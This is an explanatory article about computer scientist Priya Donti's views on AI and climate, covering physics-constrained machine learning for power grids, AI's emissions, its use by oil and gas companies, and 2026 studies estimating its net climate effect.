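# Priya Donti on responsible and equitable use of AI for climate

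## Who is Priya Donti, and how does she describe AI's effects on the climate?

Priya Donti is a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who develops machine learning for electric power grids. She is also a co-founder and chair of the nonprofit Climate Change AI. In 2025, TIME magazine named her one of the 100 most influential people in AI (Climate Change AI, 2025). Machine learning is the kind of AI that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by people, and it affects the climate in several ways. The data centres that train and run AI models use a lot of electricity. Grid operators use machine learning to forecast solar power, and oil companies use it to find oil. Much of Donti's public work concerns how these effects compare and which of them people can still influence.

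Donti entered Harvey Mudd College wanting to work on climate change and expecting to design solar panels. She preferred computer science, but for a while could not see how it related to the climate. As she recalls in Climate Change AI's *CCAI Core Team Profile*, she then found a paper arguing that grids with large amounts of renewable energy would need AI. She spent a year on a travelling fellowship, asking people in five countries what they meant by a "smart grid", and then took a PhD in computer science and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University. She joined MIT in 2023.

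Her research starts from the physics of the power grid, where the power going in must equal the power coming out at every moment and no line may carry more than its capacity. These are hard constraints, meaning that the system must never break them. In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective*, Donti notes that breaking them can black out part of the grid, killing people and costing billions of dollars. Grid operators solve large optimisation problems to decide which generators should run and how much power each should produce. The exact problems take too long to solve, so operators solve simplified versions and correct the errors as they go. In *3 Questions* (Zewe, 2026), Donti explains that these simplifications become less accurate as more renewable power joins the grid.

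A neural network, a machine learning model built from many layers of simple calculations, can produce an answer much faster, but the answer isn't guaranteed to satisfy physical constraints. In an interview for Masters of Scale's *We have a power grid problem. Can AI fix it?*, Donti said there is zero chance that a model will just happen to satisfy such a constraint. An exact balance is a single point in a continuous range, so even a very close answer violates it. She therefore builds the physical equations into the network's design, which also means the model doesn't have to learn from data what engineers already know.

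Donti reached a wider audience with *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), a survey of problems that machine learning could help solve in thirteen areas, from electricity and farming to finance. She wrote the section on electricity. The authors flagged the strategies they thought especially promising, those that would bring most of their benefits after 2040, and those whose effect on emissions was uncertain. They left out areas where they thought machine learning didn't apply, so the length of their list doesn't show how much climate work needs AI. *ACM Computing Surveys* published a version in 2022, according to the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's short biography, *Priya Donti*. Donti told Schmidt Sciences that the British government cited the paper as its reason for including climate in its national AI strategy.

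The project had begun with a lunch for about 40 people that David Rolnick, the paper's lead author, organised at a machine learning conference in 2018. A workshop the next summer drew hundreds of people, many of whom asked where to find collaborators and data. In response, Donti, Rolnick and Lynn Kaack, who researches energy and technology policy, founded Climate Change AI. The organisation dates its founding to June 2019 and its registration as a US nonprofit to June 2021. Volunteers did most of the early work. It holds workshops at machine learning conferences, advises governments, and runs a summer school and a grants programme. Donti was its executive director at first, but by April 2026 Maria João Sousa held that title (Climate Change AI, 2026).

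### AI as many technologies

Donti told Masters of Scale that when Climate Change AI began, hardly anyone discussed AI and climate change together. Now people do so constantly, and many assume that AI means ChatGPT. She spends a good part of her interviews correcting that assumption.

Donti told Roberts in *How can AI help with climate change?* that AI is any algorithm that performs a complex task. Some AI follows written rules, like Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess. But nobody can write down all the rules for some other tasks, such as recognizing a cat in a picture. A cat has ears and a tail, but the tail may be out of view, and there are too many such cases for a programmer to list. Machine learning instead extracts the pattern from many examples.

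Machine learning models vary widely in scope. A task-specific model does one job, such as forecasting solar power, and is usually much smaller than a general-purpose model, which is built for many kinds of task, like the large models behind chatbots. Donti thinks the best model for a power grid falls between the two, but closer to task-specific. Several grid problems involve the same wires and physics, so data about one problem may improve a model built for another. She would start with one task and broaden the model only where that helps.

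The distinction matters for the climate because a small model trained on little data uses far less energy than a large general-purpose one. People often ask Donti whether AI's savings in the electricity sector will make up for the electricity AI consumes. She objects that the AI producing the savings is usually a different kind from the AI consuming the electricity. The comparison is still meaningful, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever model caused it, but her objection implies that the benefits of a small forecasting model are a poor argument for building a very large chatbot.

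### The climate uses she names

Donti has given much the same list of uses since 2023. The fullest version is in MIT EECS's *Climate change and machine learning*, a report on a talk she gave in 2024.

Machine learning can turn raw data into usable information. A person can mark where forest has disappeared in a satellite image, but not in many thousands of them. The MAAP project automates this work for the Amazon and tracks deforestation in near real time, early enough for someone to intervene.

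Forecasting is already widespread on power grids. Open Climate Fix, a British nonprofit, worked with the operator of Britain's grid on forecasts that combine past demand, weather data and video of passing clouds. Donti told Resources, a podcast from the research institute Resources for the Future, that this halved the error of the operator's demand forecasts. She gave Roberts the same figure but qualified it with "I believe." Forecast errors affect emissions because operators keep coal and gas plants running on standby in case wind, sun or demand differs from the forecast. Rolnick and colleagues explain that better forecasts let operators rely less on those plants.

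Some models control a complex system directly. In commercial buildings, software reads sensors for temperature, weather and occupancy and adjusts the heating and cooling automatically. Donti told Resources that companies report energy savings of 10 to 30 percent. She also told Ganguly, in *MIT's Priya Donti on How AI can help Boost Renewable Energy*, that demonstration projects in India and elsewhere had shown savings above 20 percent. Power grids are harder to control this way, and in 2023 she said that machine learning for grid control was still mostly research, partly because researchers lacked realistic simulators to test it in.

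Predictive maintenance means finding a fault before it causes a breakdown. Donti's example is the German railway company Deutsche Bahn, which uses machine learning to spot problems in its track switches so that crews can repair them in time.

Machine learning can also speed up experiments. The startup Aionics, which works with battery manufacturers, analyses the results of past experiments to suggest what to try next. The company reports that some of its customers now design batteries ten times faster. Somebody still has to make and test the material, as Donti pointed out to Roberts, but there are fewer candidates.

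The last use Donti describes is approximating slow simulations. Climate models calculate physical processes in detail and take a very long time to run. Researchers can train a machine learning model to imitate one slow part of a climate model, then replace that part with it. Donti distinguishes this from using machine learning to predict the climate outright. A trained model keeps applying the patterns in its training data, even as climate change alters those patterns.

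The reported gains are in forecast error, design time and energy use, not tonnes of carbon dioxide, and some of the figures come from companies with a product to sell. Only the building figures translate even somewhat directly into emissions, and the amount depends on how clean the local electricity is.

### Three levels of impact

In 2022, Donti co-wrote a more systematic account, *Aligning artificial intelligence with climate change mitigation*, in *Nature Climate Change*, with Kaack as lead author. The paper sorts the effects of machine learning on greenhouse gas emissions into those of computing, immediate applications, and changes to whole systems. Donti was still using this scheme in her slides for a 2024 conference talk.

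**Computing** covers the electricity that models use and the emissions from making, transporting and discarding the hardware. Kaack and colleagues compare the energy needed to use, train and develop a model. Using a finished model once takes little energy, but a company may do so billions of times a day. Training takes about three times as much computation per example, over many passes through the data. Development takes even more, because researchers may train thousands of variants before choosing one. Small gains in accuracy can require much more computation. The larger of two versions of one image classifier needs more than two and a half times as many calculations as the smaller, and lowers the error rate from 24.6 to 23.0 percent.

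Machine learning's total emissions were still small. The whole information and communications sector caused about 1.4 percent of global emissions in 2020. Large cloud data centres accounted for 0.1 to 0.2 percent, and the authors thought machine learning likely made up less than a quarter of the data centres' workload. On those figures, machine learning in such data centres caused at most 0.05 percent of global emissions, a rough estimate that predates ChatGPT. In her 2024 talk, Donti said that machine learning's energy use was undoubtedly rising, and that running large language models had turned out to emit more than training them.

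**Immediate applications** are the short-term results of putting a model to work. This category includes the climate uses Donti lists, as well as uses that raise emissions, such as helping oil companies extract more oil or farmers manage larger herds of cattle. To measure such an effect, an analyst has to know what would have happened without the model, since a simpler statistical method or a person might have done the same job. Kaack and colleagues found few estimates of this kind. The only overall totals came from companies that sell machine learning, and those companies had not disclosed all their methods.

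**Changes to whole systems** happen when AI alters what people do and buy. Self-driving cars are the clearest example in the paper. Each car may use less fuel per kilometre, but people may travel more because travelling is easier, which economists call a rebound effect. The cars may also entrench private transport and leave less room for trains and buses. Advertising also affects emissions indirectly, when recommendation algorithms lead people to buy more products. The paper acknowledges that the line between immediate and system-level effects is hard to draw.

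They conclude that the effects easiest to measure are probably not the largest. Their reasoning seems to start from the fact that computing happens in known buildings with known owners, so measuring it is mostly a matter of fitting instruments. Donti told Roberts that the obstacles are political and organisational. But computing was a tiny share of world emissions. Applications act on energy, transport, industry and farming, where most emissions arise, so a small percentage change there can outweigh all the computing behind it. System-level changes could have even larger effects because they alter how much people produce and consume, and most of the scenarios that climate researchers use do not explicitly include AI. The argument is plausible, but Donti and her co-authors had no measurement of these larger effects to compare with the computing figures. They wrote "likely", and Kaack was more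 cautious in a statement from the Hertie School, her university in Berlin, saying "not necessarily".

Four years later, Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) quantified all three levels in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*. They added AI to DICE, a standard model of how the economy and the climate affect each other, and assumed that climate policy stays weak. In one scenario AI raises economic growth modestly, as earlier information technology did, and in the other it sets off a new industrial revolution. The last row of the table is calculated from the others by subtraction.

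| Annual emissions in 2100, billion tonnes of CO₂ | Modest growth | Industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Total without AI | 61.8 | 61.8 |
| Total with AI | 76.2 | 111.1 |
| Added by economy-wide effects | 12.8 | 21.2 |
| Added by computing | 9.9 | 40.4 |
| Saved by AI applications | about 8 | about 12 |

With modest growth, the economy-wide effects add slightly more than computing does, as Kaack and colleagues would have expected. With an industrial revolution, computing adds almost twice as much as the rest of the economy. Support for the 2022 claim is mixed, and the test covers only part of it. Ye and colleagues count applications only as a saving, so they don't separately count those that help extract oil. Their economy-wide effects cover only growth and automation, not the lock-in of private cars or changes in how people live.

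In both scenarios AI makes warming worse, by 0.1°C or 0.8°C in 2100. When Roberts asked Donti in 2023 whether AI was good or bad for the climate on balance, she said that it accelerates whatever systems people use it in. Since society was struggling to meet its climate goals, the obvious answer was that the net effect was bad. She also thought the question was misleading, because it invites people to decide for or against AI as a whole instead of shaping its particular effects. The model's results lend some support to this point. Under weak climate policy, the climate costs of AI cancel between a fifth and a quarter of its economic gains, compared with less than 4 percent under the best carbon tax that Ye and colleagues could find.

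## When does she think AI should be used for climate work, and when should it not?

Donti thinks AI is a useful tool for climate work but rejects the idea that it is a "silver bullet". In March 2026, the podcast host Rana el Kaliouby told her that the investor Reid Hoffman had called AI the "platinum bullet" for climate change, and asked whether she agreed. "Agree? No," Donti answered. She told Masters of Scale that AI plays a support role. A solar power forecast achieves something only if somebody uses it to make a decision. If a grid operator's rules kept a gas plant on standby regardless of the forecast, halving the forecast error would save no gas.

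She had made the same point to the environmental news site EcoWatch in 2024, saying that people would still have to make hard choices even with AI, and that it shouldn't be elevated above other tools.

Donti opposes what is usually called techno-solutionism, the belief that a technology can by itself solve a problem that is also political, economic or social. Branswell (2025), in *AI for good*, quotes her co-founder David Rolnick as saying that Climate Change AI's founders wanted a field that wasn't based on "techno-solutionism" and hype. Donti doesn't use the word in her interviews with Roberts, Resources, EcoWatch or Masters of Scale.

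### Cases where she advises against AI

In 2023, the host of the Resources podcast asked Donti for a climate problem that AI doesn't suit, and she named several.

Some problems depend on **value judgments**. Someone once pitched Donti the idea of collecting all of a country's data and letting AI write its public policies. She objected that people make value judgments when they choose the data and design the algorithm, so running it is just "a way to pretend that you avoided making them." Data can show how many homes a sea wall would protect and what it would cost, but not whether a town should build the wall instead of a hospital.

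AI can still give policymakers better facts. Donti gave EcoWatch the example of national emissions, which governments report themselves and have a reason to understate. Climate Trace, a coalition of nonprofits, produces independent estimates from satellite images and ground-based data.

AI is also poorly suited to questions of **cause and effect**. When people ask Donti whether AI can tell governments if a policy worked, she answers that machine learning is statistics, which captures correlation more easily than causation. Suppose a city subsidises heat pumps and its gas use falls. The subsidy may have worked, or the winter may have been mild. A model trained only on that city's gas bills can't separate the two explanations. An analyst would need a comparison, such as a similar city that had the same winter but no subsidy. Donti does see a place for machine learning within such an analysis,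 and her conference slides list causality among the research areas that matter for the climate.

Some tasks need **automation without AI**. Donti had seen people ask GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, to generate data that was hard to gather. She thought they should instead use a web scraper, a simple program that copies data from chosen websites. A generative model produces text that resembles its training data, so its figures may be plausible but false, whereas a scraper copies figures that a trusted source published. The choice is less stark than it was in 2023 because chatbots can now search the web and write a scraper themselves, but the figures still have to come from the source.

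**Small datasets** are a problem because machine learning needs enough examples to find a pattern, and Donti reminded Roberts that the pattern also has to exist. But she thinks physical knowledge and data from elsewhere can make up for some of the missing data. She told Ganguly that someone forecasting electricity demand in one part of the Indian state of Haryana could borrow data, or a trained model, from a nearby area with similar habits.

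Her last example was a **badly insulated building**. She said it makes little sense to install elaborate heating and cooling software before insulating it. Suppose the building uses 100 units of heat, the software saves 20 percent, and insulation halves the demand. Without insulation, the software saves 20 units. Insulation alone saves 50, and adding the software after insulation saves only 10 more.

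Better models would weaken the objections about scraping and small datasets, but not the objection about values, because people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do.

### Why renewable grids may need it

Donti comes closest to calling AI indispensable when discussing power grids. She told Masters of Scale that she couldn't think how anyone would optimise next-generation grids without it.

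Part of the reason is the number of devices to coordinate. A region that once had about a dozen power plants may soon have hundreds of thousands of solar panels, batteries and other devices. Solar output also changes with the weather, so operators have to recalculate more often.

The calculations must also become more exact. Operators can get by with simplified physics partly because the heavy spinning turbines of coal and gas plants slow down any disturbance, which gives automatic controls time to correct the errors. Solar panels have no spinning parts. Donti told Roberts that as they replace turbines, the grid's frequency can swing faster, so operators need more accurate physics.

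This is a strong argument for faster and more accurate calculation, but weaker evidence that only AI can provide it, because Donti's claim is based on an expert's failure to think of an alternative. She also told Resources that AI, like policy and engineering, is essential only for the jobs it suits.

Even on a grid, some uses of AI are easier to adopt than others. An operator can run a new forecasting model alongside the old one for months and switch only if the new one does better. Operators can't test an unproven controller this way on a live grid, so the shortage of realistic simulators holds back grid control.

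### What extra accuracy is worth

Donti's general test is whether a model's benefit justifies the energy it uses. As an example, she asked Roberts to imagine one model that is 99.9 percent accurate and another that needs 1,000 times more energy to reach 99.99 percent. She said the extra accuracy "may not be worth it in every use case."

Over a million predictions, the first, smaller model makes 1,000 errors and the second makes 100, but the second uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Each error prevented therefore takes about 1.1 times the energy that the smaller model uses for all million predictions.

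Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. If the models search satellite images for cleared forest, a patch that the smaller one misses will probably show up in the next image. If they warn towns about floods, one missed warning could kill people, which would matter far more than the extra energy. It also depends on when the model uses the energy. Training happens once, so if all the extra energy goes into training, the extra energy per prevented error falls as people use the model more. Over a billion predictions, it would be a thousandth of the figure above.

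Roberts suggested that AI's energy use would hardly matter once the grid ran on clean power. Donti disagreed, arguing that a clean grid becomes harder to build if every industry feels entitled to grow its electricity use without limit. In *Why your work matters for climate in more ways than you think*, her slides for a 2024 conference talk, she urged AI researchers to weigh accuracy against efficiency and to avoid wasteful training runs. She also cited research showing that a multi-purpose model can use orders of magnitude more energy per answer than a task-specific one.

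However, average accuracy is the wrong measure for controlling a power grid. In a talk that Walsh reported for MIT Sloan, Donti compared the problem with recognising cats. Researchers usually judge an image model by how often it is right, rather than by how badly wrong it is when it fails. She called this optimising for "average goodness".

An operator that adjusts its power plants every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year. At 99.99 percent accuracy, about ten would be wrong. Nine of those might be small imbalances that the automatic controls absorb, while the tenth overloads a line and starts a blackout, but the accuracy percentage doesn't distinguish between them. Donti told Zewe that people can usually mentally correct a slightly wrong chatbot answer, but an error of the same size on a grid can cut off power across a large area.

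### Building physical limits into a model

Donti places an optimisation problem inside a fast neural network so that the network satisfies a grid's hard constraints. In her slides, she calls this "optimization-in-the-loop".

In a simplified example, two power plants must together supply exactly 100 megawatts, and the first can produce no more than 58. An ordinary network might propose 60 and 43, which is close but breaks both rules. An added layer then solves a small optimisation problem to find the nearest pair of numbers that obeys both rules, which is 58 and 42. The layer is also used during training, and the network is scored on the corrected answer, so it learns to make proposals that work well after correction. A real grid has thousands of quantities and more complicated equations, and the layer has to solve its problem quickly or the speed advantage disappears.

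Donti has used the approach to schedule power plants, to design controllers that provably keep a system stable, and to improve forecasting. Ordinary training penalizes a forecast equally for being 50 megawatts too high or 50 megawatts too low, but a shortage may cost an operator far more than a surplus. Donti therefore trains the forecasting model on the cost of the decisions that follow from its predictions.

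These guarantees cover only the limits that engineers can write down. If the operator's records overstate what a line can carry, the model's output will satisfy the wrong limit. Donti told Roberts that people in the control room might keep control over some timescales, much as a driver steers a car without managing every process in the engine.

### Does the investment match the benefits?

By 2026, Donti was applying her cost-benefit test to the AI industry as a whole. She told Zewe that society's investments in AI don't currently match the benefits it wants. Most of the expansion goes into large general-purpose models, which use enormous resources. Donti thinks these models have some use, but she expects most of the benefits for energy and climate to come from other kinds of AI.

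She also objects to how people justify the spending. She told Masters of Scale that she was "sort of annoyed" by the story that building ever larger models will bring health and climate benefits, when most of those benefits don't depend on larger models. She thinks people sometimes co-opt the message that AI can help the climate and use it to push other agendas. Similarly, according to The Maybe's technology podcast episode *The Climate Cost of AI Prophecies*, the climate analyst Ketan Joshi argues that technology companies stopped talking about carbon offsets and began to promise that AI itself would solve the climate crisis.

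Donti made an earlier version of her argument in her 2024 slides, where she warned that a poor understanding of AI can divert money and attention from effective but less flashy work. Her example was a US executive order on AI. The order's energy section centred on text and on foundation models, large models that developers adapt to many tasks, but grids need many kinds of models and data. She had also told Roberts that governments shouldn't turn general climate funding into funding only for AI-and-climate projects.

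Her claim is about proportions, but she gives no figures for the benefits of either kind of model. Spending is easier to establish. The investor Andrew Beebe writes in Heatmap's *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $420 billion on data centres in 2025 and were expected to spend $745 billion in 2026.

Beebe nevertheless reaches the opposite conclusion to Donti. He concedes that AI's carbon emissions are a serious problem and notes that Google's emissions rose by more than 50 percent in five years, but he argues that AI's future climate benefits justify the risks. One of his examples is a 17-week Google trial of an AI system on 2,400 transatlantic American Airlines flights. The essay is an investor's opinion about the future, not an assessment of results. The trial is also an awkward defence of the whole build-out,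 because a system made for airline flights is closer to the specialised tools Donti favours than to a chatbot.

Better evidence on general-purpose models comes from tests of AI agents, language models that can use software and carry out a task in several steps. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built an agent from the common features of published agents and connected it to a program that solves the physics of a grid. They tested it with one model from OpenAI and one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, on tasks at six levels of difficulty. A Level 1 task was to find every point on the grid that could take a new 100-megawatt load. At Level 3, the agent had to check whether the grid around a new load would survive the failure of any single component. At Level 6, it had to consider two failures at once and suggest remedies.

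On grids of 100 and 1,000 connection points, the OpenAI version solved the Level 1 and Level 2 tasks in all ten attempts. The DeepSeek version did as well at Level 2 but failed half its Level 1 attempts, partly because of a fault in how the agent's software stored earlier results. Neither version solved any harder tasks. At Level 3, the OpenAI version spent its effort working out what counted as a failure and never sent a case to the physics program. No version returned results on grids of 10,000 points, about the size of a large transmission operator's grid.

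These results support, with some qualifications, Donti's view that general-purpose models aren't yet the tools that grids most need. Tsybina and colleagues traced the failures on large grids to the surrounding software, and a newer version of their agent can attempt the two easiest levels at 10,000 points. They left testing Claude and Gemini for future work, and stronger models have appeared since. The agent also used a conventional program for the physics. Donti's warning about blackouts applies less to an assistant that helps engineers plan than to a model that sets power plants' output itself. However, Tsybina and colleagues propose adding more engineering-specific helper functions and perhaps using a language model trained for engineering, which would make the agent more specialised, as Donti recommends.

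The advances in climate science that Donti described to EcoWatch, fast approximations of weather and climate models, were also specialised. But a general-purpose model that writes code could help a small research team build a specialised one, a benefit that is missed when AI is sorted into these two types.

### Is AI for climate a distraction?

Other critics think Donti is too hopeful. Benedetta Brevini, who studies the political economy of communication at the University of Sydney, argues that people present AI as a "magic wand" for the climate crisis and so avoid the political decision to stop extracting fossil fuels. In The Syllabus' *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble*, she says the necessary technologies, such as solar power, already exist but political will is missing. In her view, using AI to monitor forests or optimise farms helps preserve the economic system that caused the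 problem.

Brevini mentions Climate Change AI by name and predicts that the organization will probably call ChatGPT even better for forecasting, but Donti has since argued that climate work mostly needs other kinds of AI. The two agree that AI can't replace political choices, but they differ over whether existing technology is enough. Solar panels already exist, but if Donti is right about grids, running a country mostly on solar power requires calculations that today's methods can't do fast enough. Brevini shows that institutions such as the World Economic Forum make sweeping promises about AI, but doesn't show that those promises have delayed any particular climate policy. Such a delay would be hard to measure, and Donti's own concern about diverted money and attention suggests that it is possible.

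The writer Naomi Klein's views are closer to Donti's than her tone suggests. In an interview that the AI Now Institute published in February 2026, Klein called the race to build ever larger models incompatible with climate goals. She accepts that AI could help use renewable power more efficiently, but thinks such uses depend on smaller, carefully curated datasets. She said people are "very deliberately" conflating these uses with the data centre build-out. Donti makes nearly the same complaint, though Klein is readier to call the conflation intentional. Klein also finds it ironic that universities are losing money for this kind of research during an AI boom. Donti herself belonged to a consortium on planning sustainable energy systems until its funding from the US Department of Energy was cancelled.

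By October 2026, doubts like these were common. In *AI and climate*, Lacey (2026) introduced an Open Circuit podcast episode with Donti as guest by writing that people had recently asked whether AI would save the climate and now asked whether it would wreck it. In the episode notes, the programme gave its own view that the truth was "somewhere in between", and described Donti only as reflecting on how the story has changed.

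Klein and Donti disagree most clearly on what to do about the build-out of data centres. Klein thinks society can't both move off fossil fuels and cover the world in data centres, and she puts her hope in local campaigns against them. Donti told Roberts in 2023 that whether to have AI at all was "a bit of a foregone conclusion". By 2026 she was also questioning how much AI should grow. She told Masters of Scale that society should first ask whether other needs have a better claim to clean electricity, and that any data centres it chooses to accommodate should run on clean power.

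## What does she say about AI that helps oil and gas and other high-emission industries?

Running a data centre on clean power doesn't reduce the emissions from oil that its software helps a customer find. When Roberts asked Donti in 2023 whether anyone was using AI to find or burn more fossil fuels, she answered "Definitely." She said the oil and gas industry uses it to model what lies underground, optimise drilling and pipelines, and market its products.

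To model what lies underground, survey crews send sound waves into the rock, record the echoes and turn them into a picture of where oil and gas may lie. Greenpeace (2020) explains in *Oil in the Cloud* that machine learning can fill gaps in this data and shorten the processing. The Boston Consulting Group says that processing 3D survey data used to take a year and can now take two weeks (Inside Climate News, *AI Applications for Oil and Gas Companies Worsen Climate Pollution*). Better pictures mean fewer dry wells, so companies can afford to drill in places that once looked too risky.

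The best-documented drilling case is in the Permian Basin, an oil region in Texas and New Mexico. *Counting own goals* (Roussilhe, Dromard and Mitra, 2026) describes how Microsoft supplies XTO Energy, a subsidiary of ExxonMobil, with sensors that measure temperature, pressure and flow at each well. Cloud software analyses the readings and helps managers run hundreds of wells. In 2019, Microsoft said the system could add up to 50,000 barrels a day by 2025, about 5 percent of ExxonMobil's planned output in the region.

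Predictive maintenance, which Donti praises on German railways, also helps pipelines. Greenpeace notes that too little pipeline capacity often limits how much oil companies produce, so a pipeline that breaks down less often can let them pump more.

The oil industry was using Nvidia's graphics chips before today's chatbots existed. Roussilhe and colleagues report that oil exploration was one of the first uses of CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2006 so that customers could program the chips for work other than graphics.

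### Advertising, cattle and cars

Donti also names targeted advertising and on-demand delivery, industries that people don't usually connect with AI and the climate. She told EcoWatch that they increase consumption "without necessarily always making us happier," which leaves little benefit to weigh against the emissions in her cost-benefit test.

Livestock farming is more like oil, because AI that lowers costs can also increase emissions. Software that lets one farmer manage a larger herd lowers the cost of each animal, and cattle emit methane, a powerful greenhouse gas. The same software might also keep animals healthier and so reduce the emissions per kilogram of beef. Whether total emissions fall then depends on how much the herd grows.

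Self-driving cars could entrench private transport, but Donti considers their effects "very shapeable". She told Roberts that developers could instead use the technology to help people connect between kinds of transport, including public transport. A city can influence that choice through its roads, fares and licences, but it has much less influence over what happens to oil after a company sells it.

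### Where the $425 billion figure comes from

Donti often cites a figure from *Oil in the Cloud* to show the scale of AI in oil and gas, but she has described it in different ways. She told Roberts that AI would generate "hundreds of billions of dollars in value" for the industry by the middle of the decade. In a ClimateTech talk she put it at $400 billion in profit, and in 2024 she told EcoWatch that Greenpeace had estimated $425 billion in revenue by 2025.

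Greenpeace credited the estimate to the consultancy Accenture, which had said that "advanced analytics and modeling" could be worth up to $425 billion to the industry by 2025. Greenpeace's footnote leads to the World Economic Forum's *Digital Transformation Initiative*, a 2017 white paper written with Accenture that has a foreword by BP's chief executive.

In that paper, value to the industry means operating profit, and the $425 billion is the total for 2016 to 2025, an average of only $42.5 billion a year. "Profit" is therefore the most accurate of Donti's three descriptions and "revenue" the least. The distinction matters for the climate because a company can raise its profit by cutting costs, without selling more oil.

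The figure also doesn't match the uses Donti lists. The white paper left out the effects of new underground surveying and drilling methods, and said there was too little evidence to value "cognitive computing" properly. Most of what it did value was ordinary digital technology, such as maintenance software and remote control rooms. It also predicted that digitalisation would cut emissions by about 1.3 billion tonnes over the decade, but 900 million of those tonnes came from customers switching to renewables and electric cars.

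Donti told EcoWatch that she hadn't seen anyone go back and check the $425 billion figure, and nobody appears to have done so since. There are reasons to think it was too high. Greenpeace cites an estimate from the research firm BloombergNEF that oil companies would spend $2.5 billion on cloud computing and advanced analytics in 2020. A profit of $42.5 billion a year would be 17 times that, though the two firms may have counted different things. Roussilhe and colleagues cite a review which found that few digital technologies had matured in the industry by 2024, and that companies were still scaling up deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most recent advances. The $425 billion is best read as a consultancy's forecast of what digital technology might earn, and it doesn't measure how much extra oil AI has helped produce.

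### AI as an accelerator

Donti's broader argument doesn't depend on that figure. She credits others with the idea that AI is an accelerator, and told Roberts that companies will deploy it where there is the most money to pay for it. In 2023 she thought oil and gas still had more money than renewables, although this was changing. She therefore suspects AI's net effect is bad and wants people to steer its uses.

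Roussilhe and colleagues tested part of this with tables that record what each sector of the world economy buys from the others. Oil and gas companies bought about $48 billion of digital goods and services in 2022, up from $20 billion in 2000. They spent more than four times as much as renewable and nuclear energy companies. The tables can't separate AI from telephone service or even printing, and Roussilhe and colleagues stress that the tables don't show whether the purchases increased production.

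Yet more investment has gone to renewables. The same paper cites $2.2 trillion for renewables and $1.1 trillion for fossil fuels in 2025. The comparison is loose because the data come from different years, but it suggests that digital technology doesn't simply follow investment the way Donti's argument would predict. Oil companies have used seismic computing for decades and may just have more uses for digital technology.

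Her argument that AI, as an accelerator, makes a bad situation worse also assumes that it speeds up harmful activities at least roughly as much as helpful ones. If AI made solar power much cheaper and oil only slightly cheaper, emissions could fall even in a society that was missing its climate goals.

### What the 2026 studies found

A 2026 study in the journal *npj Climate Action* compares the two sides. Its lead authors, Will and Holly Alpine, worked on sustainability at Microsoft and, Grist reports, resigned in 2024 over the company's work for oil and gas. They now run the Enabled Emissions Campaign. Enabled emissions are greenhouse gases released because AI made an activity such as oil extraction cheaper or more productive. The study's other authors are Nathan Geldner, an independent researcher, and Maksym Chepeliev of Purdue University, according to Public Citizen's *New Peer-Reviewed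 Study Finds that AI Boosts Fossil Fuels More than Renewables*.

The team entered reported and forecast gains from AI in fossil fuels and renewables into a model of the world economy as increases in productivity. In the model, more productive extraction lowers the price of oil, so people buy more, and this affects other industries. The researchers varied AI adoption from none to heavy and matched the model to the International Energy Agency's projections for 2035.

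They found that AI would add between 0.47 and 1.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or 1.2 to 4.8 percent of the world's energy-related emissions in 2024. According to Axios' *AI could help unlock more oil — and emissions*, emissions fell in the 64 scenarios only when AI gave fossil fuels no productivity gain. To keep emissions level, AI would have to improve renewables four to five times as much as it improved oil and gas. Much of that ratio may reflect the fact that fossil fuels supply over 80 percent of the world's primary energy, so a 1 percent gain there acts on at least four times as much energy as a 1 percent gain elsewhere.

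The paper puts enabled emissions at 3.3 to 13.3 times those of data centres, which implies about 140 million tonnes for the data centres. In a climate and economic model also from 2026, Ye and colleagues start from 220 million tonnes because they include hardware manufacturing. With that figure, the ratio would be about 2 to 8.

The study's weakest inputs are its figures for fossil fuel gains, which come from oil companies' own reports. A company has good reason to tell investors that its AI is working. *Artificial intelligence may accelerate oil extraction, but also increase emissions* notes that the model leaves out methane and data centres, which lowers the estimate. The model also leaves out possible breakthroughs in clean technology, such as fusion. Jon Koomey, an energy researcher who wasn't involved, told Wired, in an article republished by Grist, that nobody yet knows the net effect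 for sure, but he called the study a credible attempt to find out.

Ye and colleagues reach the same conclusion without separately counting the applications that help extract oil. They assume that AI applications will cut emissions by 3 billion tonnes in 2035, midway between two published estimates, but still find that total emissions rise. To offset the rise, the applications would have to cut the carbon released per unit of economic activity by about 28 percent if AI raises growth modestly, and by about 90 percent if it sets off a new industrial revolution.

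MIT Sloan reports a similar result from John Sterman, who used the climate simulator En-ROADS. If AI made the world economy 25 percent larger, expected warming in 2100 would rise from 3.3°C to 3.6°C. All three models support Donti's guess about the net effect, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because they all start from an economy that still runs mainly on fossil fuels. For example, Ye and colleagues' main scenario has a carbon price of $6 a tonne in 2020, rising to only about $43 by 2100.

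### Replies from industry and economists

The American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil lobby, told Axios that the industry is producing more energy while reducing emissions. This may be true of emissions from wells and refineries, but most of the carbon dioxide comes from burning the fuel. According to Greenpeace's figures, a barrel of typical US crude causes about 0.51 tonnes of carbon dioxide over its whole life, including about 0.43 from burning it. If a company eliminated all the other emissions but sold 19 percent more oil, total emissions would stay about the same unless other companies sold less.

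A better reply from economics rests on that last condition. Extra oil from Texas lowers the world price, so some producers elsewhere pump less. Greenpeace accepts this in its estimate for ExxonMobil. Burning all the oil and gas that Microsoft said its technology could add would release 7.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Research on oil markets suggests that each extra barrel raises world consumption by only about half a barrel, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.8, so Greenpeace reduced its estimate to 3.4 million tonnes, counting only the oil. Roussilhe and colleagues made no such adjustment and arrived at 6.7 million tonnes. Both estimates are based on the increase Microsoft promised, not on records of what the wells actually produced.

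Displacement therefore shrinks enabled emissions without removing them. A model of the whole economy, like the Alpines', should already allow for it.

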